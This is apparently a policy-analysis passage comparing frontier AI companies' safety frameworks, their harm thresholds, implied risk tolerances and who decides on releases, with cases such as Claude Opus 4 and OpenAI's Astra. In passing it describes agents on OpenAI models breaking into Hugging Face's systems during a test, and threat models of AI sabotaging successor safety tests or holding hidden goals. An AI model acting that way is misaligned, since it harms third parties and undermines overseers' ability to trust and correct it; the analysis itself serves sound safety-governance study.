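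Meta has nearly the same rule, and accepts that some catastrophic harms will not meet it because they unfold gradually or are partly reversible. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to other safety processes. Yet one of Meta's listed outcomes is large financial loss from fraud and scams at scale, which builds up victim by victim. If two million people each lost $5,000 over two years, the total would be $10 billion. Meta could count that as a catastrophic outcome, but the loss might not qualify under OpenAI's legal document unless two years of fraud count as one incident.

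OpenAI and Anthropic also say that they deal with lesser or different harms outside their frameworks, Anthropic through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Those measures may be good, but a framework's conditions for releasing a model don't apply to harms outside its scope, however many people those harms eventually affect.

An AI model will rarely be the only cause of a disaster, since somebody also has to obtain the materials, carry out the attack and evade the police. The test in OpenAI's legal document is whether the model would "materially contribute". Meta's is whether it would "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor. Until April 2026 Meta's main test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" the outcome, and it now defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor". The change matters because if a terrorist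 could have managed with a rival's model or a good textbook, Meta's model would probably not be essential, though it might well be a material factor.

Anthropic's framework goes furthest in covering indirect causes of harm. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems whose sabotage could irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely, even if nobody is hurt at the time. A system that secretly corrupted the safety tests for its successor would be an example, even if the catastrophe came years later or never came.

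### The reasons companies give

OpenAI gives one reason for the figure in its Preparedness Framework: it set "a high bar" so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size. This is a sensible reason to concentrate on very large harms, but it does not explain why the bar is thousands of people instead of hundreds or tens of thousands.

It also doesn't explain how the casualties relate to the money. A threshold of 2,000 people or $200 billion treats the two as equally severe, which implies a rate of $100 million per person killed or gravely injured. A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion implies $20 million per death, and xAI's former threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion implies $10 million. Whoever set these thresholds probably picked round numbers for deaths and dollars separately rather than choosing the rates deliberately. But the rates affect which scenarios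 a company covers, and a company with a high dollar figure will leave out many costly attacks that kill few people.

OpenAI has less need to explain the figure in its legal document, because a legislature chose it. xAI stated its figure of a hundred deaths without giving a reason. Anthropic doesn't explain why it compares novel weapons with COVID-19 rather than a smaller epidemic. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) similarly criticized the capability thresholds in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. The company had not explained how it arrived at them, and had written that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

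Companies that avoid numbers explain their choice somewhat more openly. Microsoft says that qualitative thresholds give it "important flexibility" while understanding of AI risk is still developing. Meta cites a lack of consensus, in the industry and in regulation, on how to define some of the terms. These are fair reasons to expect a definition to change but, since OpenAI has been able to publish two, weaker reasons not to have a provisional one.

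### The missing probability

None of the definitions in the table limits how likely the harm may be, so companies with the same definition could accept very different risks. Suppose two companies both define severe harm as 2,000 deaths. One accepts a yearly chance of one in 100 that its model will contribute to such an event, and the other accepts a chance of one in 100,000. On average, the first is accepting 20 deaths a year and the second one death every 50 years.

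Companies that explain what risk they will accept do so in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, uses the phrase "sufficiently minimize". In its legal document, OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, from cyberattack and from loss of control. It then decides whether the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", but gives no figure for what is acceptable. xAI describes a similar procedure, also without a numerical limit, and says that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict.

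Google DeepMind comes close to including probability in its thresholds. Its biological threshold, for example, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". In statistics, expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, so a one in 1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths is an expected harm of five deaths. If Google DeepMind is using the term in this sense, the threshold needs a figure for how much expected harm is too much, but it doesn't have one. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

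Anthropic may eventually give readers a risk estimate without a limit to compare it with. Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models, and its policy requires the reports to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat. But the policy sets no maximum, and because Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, it can accept more risk if it expects larger benefits.

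Meta publishes numerical criteria for accepting risk, but they are test scores. In its illustrative example, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. The minimum is 40 per cent when the model is tested against a typical range of attempts to get round its safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60 per cent of those attempts and still meet this criterion, although Meta may require higher scores from more capable models. Estimating the chance of an attack from such a score would also require estimates of how many people will try, how much an unsafe answer helps them, and how often they would succeed without it.

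Microsoft suggests that countries might set the missing limit, writing that better methods of assessing risk will be needed "if countries are to meaningfully calibrate risk thresholds". Meanwhile, its executives approve a model when they are satisfied, among other things, that its marginal benefits outweigh "any residual risk".

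## From a severe harm to a capability threshold

Nobody can test how many people an AI model will kill, so a company that has defined severe harm, in figures or in words, has to work backwards from that harm to an ability its staff can test for. It chooses which kinds of harm to plan for, imagines how a model might lead to one of them, works out what prevents that today, and then describes a model that would remove the obstacle. Most of this is research, but at every stage someone also has to decide which risks are worth guarding against, and companies rarely say which parts are research and which are decisions of this kind.

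Biological weapons are the easiest case to follow from beginning to end, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for them.

### Choosing the harms

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives the name Tracked Categories to the capabilities it measures most closely. There are three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability belongs on the list if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

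1. plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm;
2. measurable: OpenAI has or can build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
3. severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm;
4. net new: people could not bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI;
5. instantaneous or irremediable: people suffer the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

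Biological weapons easily meet the criteria for a capability threshold. A contagious agent could kill thousands of people and would keep spreading after its release, and a novice with the tools available in 2021 would have had little chance of making one.

Measurability differs from the other criteria because it has nothing to do with how bad a harm would be. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower group, called Research Categories, for capabilities that do not yet meet all five criteria, even though a nuclear attack would clearly be severe. OpenAI does not say which criterion is unmet, but it mentions the complexity of handling classified information, which would make testing harder. Google DeepMind, by contrast, includes nuclear and radiological weapons in the same two thresholds as chemical and biological ones. It makes sense to build a testing programme around risks that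 staff can test for, but people outside the company might not want a harm to get less attention because it is hard to measure.

Whether an outcome is net new depends heavily on how someone describes it. A chemical attack by a religious cult is not new, since Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but an attack by one person with an undergraduate degree and a small budget might be. OpenAI's wording allows an outcome to count as new because of its scale, its cost or the person responsible, so whoever writes the description has a good deal of control over whether the outcome qualifies.

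The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of the practices of the Forum's member companies, gives four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. They largely match OpenAI's criteria but do not include measurability. The Forum adds that an unlikely risk can still be credible, and that sufficiently catastrophic potential justifies including low-probability scenarios. A company can therefore include a risk under either set of criteria without estimating its likelihood.

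The Forum also argues that governments everywhere generally acknowledge these risks, whereas views of other AI risks may vary by culture. This is a fair defence of letting companies choose the domains, at least for biological weapons, which most countries have renounced by treaty. The defence is weaker for domains on which companies disagree. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which is not one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories. Both companies have thresholds for cyberattack, but Anthropic's policy does not list a separate cyberattack threshold in its table of thresholds.

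### Imagining the attacker

Once a company has chosen a domain, it writes a threat model. According to the Forum, analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how AI could help cause it, or they may start from a model's abilities and ask how someone could misuse them. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. The evidence comes from expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises, forecasts of AI progress and the history of comparable technologies.

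Koessler and colleagues say that a complete set of scenarios would be ideal but is extremely difficult to achieve for a general-purpose technology, so they suggest starting with a small number of key ones. Google DeepMind similarly analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. Leaving out a scenario affects the threshold in the same way as giving it a probability of zero, so someone has to decide how speculative a path can be before the company stops planning for it.

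Someone also has to decide which attackers to worry about. OpenAI has one biological threat model in which novices make known weapons, and another in which experts make something new. It associates the first with more frequent terrorist attacks and the second with events that could cause millions of deaths. Suppose one threat would lead to ten attacks that each killed 2,000 people, and another would create a one in 100 chance of a pandemic that killed two million. Both have an expected toll of 20,000 deaths. Biological evidence isn't enough to decide whether a small chance of an enormous disaster is worse than a near certainty of several smaller ones, so a company that can work on only one of these threats has to make that judgment.

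OpenAI says it will build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. But because biological threats could be more severe, it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both. A model that was unusually good at chemistry relative to biology might therefore reach a dangerous level of capability before the tests showed it.

### Finding the bottleneck

An attacker has to succeed at several stages in a row to cause a disaster. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are three stages. 50 per cent of attackers get through the first, 20 per cent of those who reach the second get through it, and 5 per cent of those who reach the third get through it. The chance of getting through all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent.

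A model that guaranteed success at the first stage would only double the overall chance of success, from 0.5 to 1 per cent. A model that raised the chance of success at the third stage from 5 to 30 per cent would multiply the overall chance by six, to 3 per cent, even though most attackers who reached that stage would still fail. The third stage is therefore the bottleneck, and a company should pay most attention to abilities that help with it.

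The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends "bottleneck assessments", which examine whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at certain tasks. Broadly, these are developing ideas, acquiring materials and equipment, helping with design, helping with release, and carrying out biological research autonomously. The Forum wants developers to consider the results together, because abilities that seem harmless separately may be harmful in combination.

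Experts may disagree about which stage is the bottleneck, but that is a factual question. How much a company should rely on a barrier it doesn't control is also partly a question of responsibility. The Forum notes that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* agrees that physical access remains a barrier but adds that such barriers "are not absolute". The more a company relies on them, the more capable a model it can release without extra safeguards. It then in effect uses laboratories and suppliers as part of its own safety system, even if they haven't agreed to this or don't know about it.

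### The thresholds compared

In May 2025, the Forum compared its members' biological thresholds and found that they differed only slightly. Each company asked whether a model could significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since reworded their thresholds. The current thresholds differ in which people they cover, what baseline they use, and how much help they allow.

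| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Baseline | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | anyone with a basic relevant technical background | create known biological or chemical threats | tools available in 2021 | "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, Critical | an expert, or nobody | develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or have the model complete the whole process | not stated | enough to "enable" an expert, or to do without people |
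| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | not stated | enough to "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | a well-resourced team | develop and deploy novel weapons that could cause catastrophic harm | for example, the best AI models of 2023 | enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
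| Google DeepMind, critical level | "low to medium resourced actors" | carry out reference scenarios | no generative AI | enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | "low to medium resourced actors" | carry out reference scenarios | no generative AI | enough for a "material risk" of significant but not severe harm |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the less skilled attacker by education, while Google DeepMind uses resources. If a model helped an unemployed biologist with a doctorate and no money recreate a known pathogen, the case would fall within Google DeepMind's threshold because she is a low-resourced actor. It would arguably fall outside OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons because she has far more than a basic technical background. The results would be reversed for a wealthy amateur, though whether the case fell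 outside Google DeepMind's threshold could depend on what "medium resourced" means.

The choice of baseline determines which improvements count as uplift. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so OpenAI counts nearly all the help that today's chatbots can give. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline that includes the best models of 2023, so it doesn't count help those models could already provide. Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI but names no year, so it would rise if search engines or laboratory equipment became much better without generative AI.

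A fixed baseline prevents what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each new model adds 0.001 expected attacks a year compared with the model before it. Developers who always compare a new model with the last one would see only a tiny change each time, but after a hundred models they would have added one expected attack every ten years. Comparing each model with a 2021 baseline would make the total increase obvious. The Forum objects to fixed baselines because threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and because a careful company could fall behind if others ignored the old standard.

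A company can use both baselines. Google DeepMind uses the fixed one, which ignores generative AI, to decide whether a model has reached a threshold that triggers extra scrutiny. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release, it may consider what other public models can do. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

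The remaining element is the amount of help, or uplift, that a model provides. Companies generally qualify uplift with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that because nobody has defined these words, developers "must still exercise judgment" about what is acceptable, and it thinks agreeing on a definition might be useful. Google DeepMind's critical threshold includes neither a word like these nor a number. Read literally, it would cover a model that raised the chance of a mass-casualty attack by one in a billion, though the company presumably means a larger increase.

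For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can stand in for a scarce human expert, rather than whether its help is significant. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. This test is easier to apply because the team either still needs the specialist or doesn't. But it still involves a judgment about how much help is too much, since it counts only near-complete replacement. A model that did most of the specialist's work and left the hardest part to a human might not count, although it could let the specialist get much more done.

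### Starting from the risk instead

Starting from a risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, is one way to decide what "significantly" should mean. A company or regulator first sets the risk threshold, then uses a threat model to look for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed it unless the company added safeguards. It can draw on near misses, smaller incidents and trends, and test how much the answer changes under different assumptions.

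An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of risk threshold. Suppose there are four attempts a year to carry out a biological attack, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. Now a developer wants to release a model that would raise the chance of success without changing the number of attempts.

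If society tolerates 0.001 extra attacks a year, the total may rise to 0.021 and the chance of success to only 0.525 per cent. If it tolerates 0.1, the total may rise to 0.12 and the chance of success to 3 per cent. In general, with *n* attempts a year, a starting chance *p* and a tolerance of *T* extra attacks a year, the chance of success may rise to *p* + *T*/*n*. The table also includes a tolerance between these two.

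| Extra attacks tolerated a year | One extra attack every | Chance of success may rise to | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.525% | 1.05 times |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 1% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 3% | 6 times |

The company can also use the tolerance to decide which ability to test for. In the three-stage attack described earlier, a chance of 3 per cent corresponds to a model that raises success at the bottleneck, the hardest stage, from 5 to 30 per cent. A chance of 0.525 per cent corresponds to a rise from 5 to 5.25 per cent. Testers would check whether the first model gets a novice through that stage three times in ten. With the second, almost any noticeable help would exceed the tolerance.

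Most people would call a model's help significant if it made attackers six times as likely to succeed, but not if it made them only one twentieth more likely to. An increase of one twentieth is already the limit for anyone who tolerates only 0.001 extra attacks a year. A threshold that requires "significant" help therefore rules out the strictest tolerances before anyone has discussed them.

Running the calculation in reverse gives the tolerance a company has implied but not stated. If the company takes "significantly" to mean at least doubling an attacker's chance of success, on these figures it accepts up to 0.02 extra attacks a year from a model just below the threshold. If it means a fivefold increase, it accepts up to 0.08, or one extra attack every 12 or 13 years.

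Koessler and colleagues warn against stating an increase in risk only as a proportion. They point out that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Here too, with 400 attempts a year instead of four, merely doubling the chance of success would add two successful attacks a year.

They list several advantages of starting with a risk threshold. A company can measure different dangers in the same unit, so that it doesn't unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. It also commits to a limit before it sees the results, when it has less reason to persuade itself that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

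But they want a risk threshold to inform the capability threshold, not determine it. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still leave the threshold unchanged, because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Either reason could be sound, but both would also be convenient for a company under commercial pressure. The method would constrain such a company mainly by making it explain its decision.

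### SaferAI's indicators

The AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI proposes a stricter version in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The framework starts with a risk tolerance, defined as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. It favours expressing this as probability multiplied by severity. While that remains too difficult, it allows a company to describe the harm in words and put a number only on the probability. Its example is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

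The company then turns the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator is a sign that safeguards are working, such as how often they stop an attacker. If a model reaches a certain score on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a corresponding score on the control indicator. If they can't, development has to stop until they can.

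Any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the level of capability and the strength of the safeguards) determine the third. In the invented example, suppose the tolerance is 0.01 extra attacks a year and a new model would raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 3 per cent for an attacker who got its full help. Without safeguards, the model would add 0.1 attacks a year, so the safeguards can fail against at most one attacker in ten. If testers find that half of attackers get past the safeguards, the model would add 0.05 attacks a year. The developer could strengthen the safeguards, or reduce the model's abilities until it raised the chance of success to no more than 1 per cent. If the developer did neither and released the model, it would have to admit that its real tolerance was five times what it had stated.

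Campos and colleagues think that developers often have only the second of these options, because there are few safeguards against the gravest risks. Like Koessler and colleagues, they observe that developers who state no risk tolerance still set one implicitly, and they would prefer regulators to set it through a democratically legitimate process. Until regulators do, they think companies should consult the public, state their own tolerance, and justify any large departure from other industries' norms.

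Tolerance is defined as a total for all AI systems, so developers have to share it. Suppose that society tolerates 0.1 extra attacks a year from AI and that there are five developers. If each one uses the whole allowance, and their models help different attackers or help at different stages of an attack, the total could be several times the limit. If they divide it equally, each gets 0.02, and a model must not more than double the chance of success. Somebody has to divide the allowance, but no developer has the authority to set the others' shares.

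### Where the numbers would come from

Companies can measure a model's score on a test, but to estimate how many attacks that score would lead to, they mostly have to rely on human judgment. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. The survey might ask which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malicious software into a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Those tasks then become the test. Unlike a score on an ordinary benchmark, a score on this test corresponds to an estimate of real-world risk, although the estimate is only as good as the experts' judgment.

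The Frontier Model Forum says that estimates of frontier AI risk are still mostly qualitative, whereas nuclear engineers can often base theirs on records of how frequently components have failed. Qualitative assessments still contain judgments about likelihood. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models (roughly, undetected goals that conflict with Anthropic's) is "very unlikely". It also judges that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". To compare these conclusions with a risk tolerance, a reader would need to know what range of probabilities each phrase covers.

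Experts may give very different estimates, and the differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. In the invented example, estimates of the number of attempts might range from one to 16 a year, and estimates of the present chance of success from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent. The expected number of successful attacks without the new model could then range from 0.001 a year (one in a thousand years) to 0.4 a year (two in five years).

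Uncertainty about how likely attackers are to succeed today does not affect the threshold, because the permitted rise in their chance of success is *T*/*n*. With a tolerance of 0.1, that rise is 10 percentage points if there is one attempt a year and about 0.6 points if there are 16. Disagreement over the number of attempts therefore changes the threshold by a factor of 16, while moving from the loosest tolerance in the table to the strictest changes it by a factor of 100. Other figures would give other ratios, but with these, people who argued only about the evidence would neglect the larger disagreement, which is over the tolerance.

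### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The companies reply that nobody can estimate the risks well enough for such calculations to govern decisions, which is also the Forum's reason for preferring capability thresholds. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI makes a related point about structured arguments for safety. It would like them to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power but says that this is difficult because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability.

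Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. Rare disasters are hard to estimate in any industry, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies could also manipulate the estimates, since a company that must stay below a numerical limit has a reason to produce low ones, and the uncertainty makes this easier. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to have different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily skew the overall estimate.

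Experiments would not settle the matter either. In a trial, volunteers might attempt a harmless task as difficult as a real attack, half of them with the model and half without. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.5 to 3 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need about 1.3 million in each to detect a rise from 0.5 to 0.525 per cent, so a company that adopted the stricter tolerance could never show by such a trial that its model complied.

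The companies are right that a risk estimate should not automatically permit a release at 0.099 extra attacks a year and forbid it at 0.101, but that doesn't justify leaving the tolerance unstated. A company that says a model becomes dangerous once it can help a novice make a known weapon is already relying on a view about how many novices would try and how often they would succeed. If nobody can estimate those things, nobody can know that the capability threshold is in the right place, even though it is easier to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold than a risk threshold.

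Rough estimates can also be good enough to decide on. If there are again between one and 16 attempts a year, the model that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 3 per cent would add between 0.025 and 0.4 attacks a year. Anyone who tolerates only 0.001 added attacks a year should reject the model whichever figure is right, and anyone who tolerates 0.5 should accept it. The decision has to wait for better evidence, or depend on how cautious to be without it, only if the tolerance is between 0.025 and 0.4. A company that has not stated a tolerance can't tell which of these situations it is in.

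Better estimates would not determine how much risk to tolerate either, which the Forum itself says requires public discussion. In the meantime, its members could publish provisional tolerances with the ranges of their estimates and invite people to object.

Companies would also need governments' help with the arithmetic. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on how many malicious actors there are, what they want and what they can do. In the invented example, the developer could study how much its model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it would have to ask a government whether there are four attempts a year or 16.

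## Who rules that a threshold is crossed

A capability threshold takes effect only when somebody rules that a model has reached it. Somebody must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make both decisions themselves. Outsiders can test the models and criticise the reasoning, and a few now work inside the companies, but executives or internal councils make the final decisions.

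### OpenAI's advisory group

Before OpenAI deploys a model covered by its Preparedness Framework, staff run a set of automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that staff chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. They test a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

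The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can rule that the model has crossed the threshold, rule that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. In making its ruling, the group considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores. This is sensible because tests can be faulty, but it means an outsider who knew every score still couldn't be sure of the ruling.

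If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI staff write a second report on the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the residual risk. An advisory group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing them. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without waiting for its advice.

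The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the leadership's decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had asked for more information on many other occasions. A delay gives staff time to gather evidence or strengthen the safeguards, but the leadership still makes the next decision unless the committee steps in again.

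### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic's internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues and, in most cases, trusted outsiders criticise the draft, which then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy. Under the policy, these two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The officer also decides what the policy means where it is unclear.

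Once they have approved the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The policy requires both bodies to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. Otherwise, it gives them notice of the decision but no vote. On paper, Anthropic's board has less power over these decisions than OpenAI's committee. The practical difference may be smaller, since a board can usually overrule or replace its chief executive whatever a safety policy says, and the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board.

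Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each new model, so it makes some decisions before publishing a full account of them. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For a model that only staff use, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks, so staff could use the model for a month before anyone outside the company reads about those risks. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic reviews whether the decision to use the model internally still seems reasonable.

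### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has published less about its decision-makers. The February 2025 version of its framework left approval to the appropriate corporate governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council. One of these bodies had to find the safety case adequate before a model became generally available. The framework did not name an individual with final authority, so an outsider could learn that a council had approved a release but not who on it was responsible.

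| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | staff, sometimes with outside testers | internal experts | staff |
| Who reviews the assessment | Safety Advisory Group | colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | a corporate governance body |
| Who decides | chief executive or a designee | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | a corporate governance body |
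| Who can overrule them under the framework | the board's Safety and Security Committee | board and Trust, but only where marginal risk plays a major role | nobody named |

### When safeguards are good enough

Whether a company releases a model that has crossed a threshold depends on its standard for safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To apply this standard, staff list the plausible ways the harm could occur, choose safeguards against each, and set how effective each safeguard must be.

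The framework's examples of arguments staff might then make also contain undefined standards. For instance, staff might argue that monitoring will catch malicious users "within an acceptable time frame" and before they achieve "an unacceptable scale of harm". Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group and then the chief executive decide what those phrases mean for a particular model, and therefore how much harm OpenAI will accept.

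Anthropic recommends that AI companies have a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it uses a different standard for its own decisions. It commits to requiring such an argument only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, its Risk Reports must discuss whether it meets the recommended standard, but the policy doesn't forbid a release that falls short. Its executives decide whether the models' benefits justify the risks.

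The choice of standard can change the decision even when everyone agrees on the evidence. In the invented example of biological attacks, attackers succeed an average of 0.02 times a year without the new model. Suppose the model would raise this to 0.03 even with every safeguard in place. A 50% increase probably counts as "significantly more likely", so the developer could not make the strong argument that Anthropic recommends. OpenAI's leaders would have to decide whether one extra attack a century was a small enough risk. Anthropic's executives could approve the model if they expected it to save more people through medical research than the extra attacks would kill.

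The standards also differ in what happens when evidence is thin. A developer required to make a strong argument would fail if it knew too little to make one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group likewise has to be confident in the safeguards before it recommends deployment, but the chief executive may accept the remaining risk without that recommendation. Under Anthropic's comparison of risks and benefits, the executives have to judge how much weight to give what they don't know.

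### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included tighter security for the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous conversations. The company had designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

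Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, but it had not concluded that the model had the ability, and it called the protections precautionary and provisional. In one of its trials, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model did markedly better than those with only the internet. The improvement was too large to dismiss but smaller than what Anthropic would have considered clearly dangerous.

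This was enough under Anthropic's policy, which since October 2024 had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. A model that might have reached one therefore needed the stronger protections. Anthropic had previously specified its tests in advance, but it stopped partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The new rule gave executives more room for judgment but also required them to apply the protections when in doubt. They could do so without first settling whether a novice with Opus 4 could make a weapon.

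Anthropic also decided what the protections had to withstand. On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended its security standard to exclude theft of the model by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. That may well be right, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the change, and Anthropic then ruled Opus 4 safe to release under the amended standard.

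Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. This time the threshold was AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a similar case, setting out the risks from a model with goals of its own and how it had dealt with them.

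So in both cases the company took something close to the required precaution without ruling that the model had crossed the threshold. This is a good way to deal with uncertainty when the precaution is manageable, such as adding classifiers or writing a report. Executives would find it much harder to withhold a valuable model if they only suspected that it had crossed the threshold.

### Astra at the Critical level

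Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act through tools.

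OpenAI had already slowed its training for a different reason. During a cybersecurity test, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

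On 1 September OpenAI ruled that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had solved every task in a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that were not yet public. Experts then tested it on a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and it found ways through the defences of both.

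A model can meet the threshold by planning and carrying out novel attacks on well-protected targets from a general instruction, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The announcement describes success against only a few systems, so OpenAI had to judge that a model able to defeat those could defeat many others. OpenAI made the cautious judgment, but another company with the same results and a launch date to meet could have asked for evidence from more systems.

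#### The missing Critical standard

OpenAI's framework has an unusually strict rule for models at this level, which requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 framework described safeguards in detail only for the High level, and OpenAI said it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. It had not published a new version when it designated Astra.

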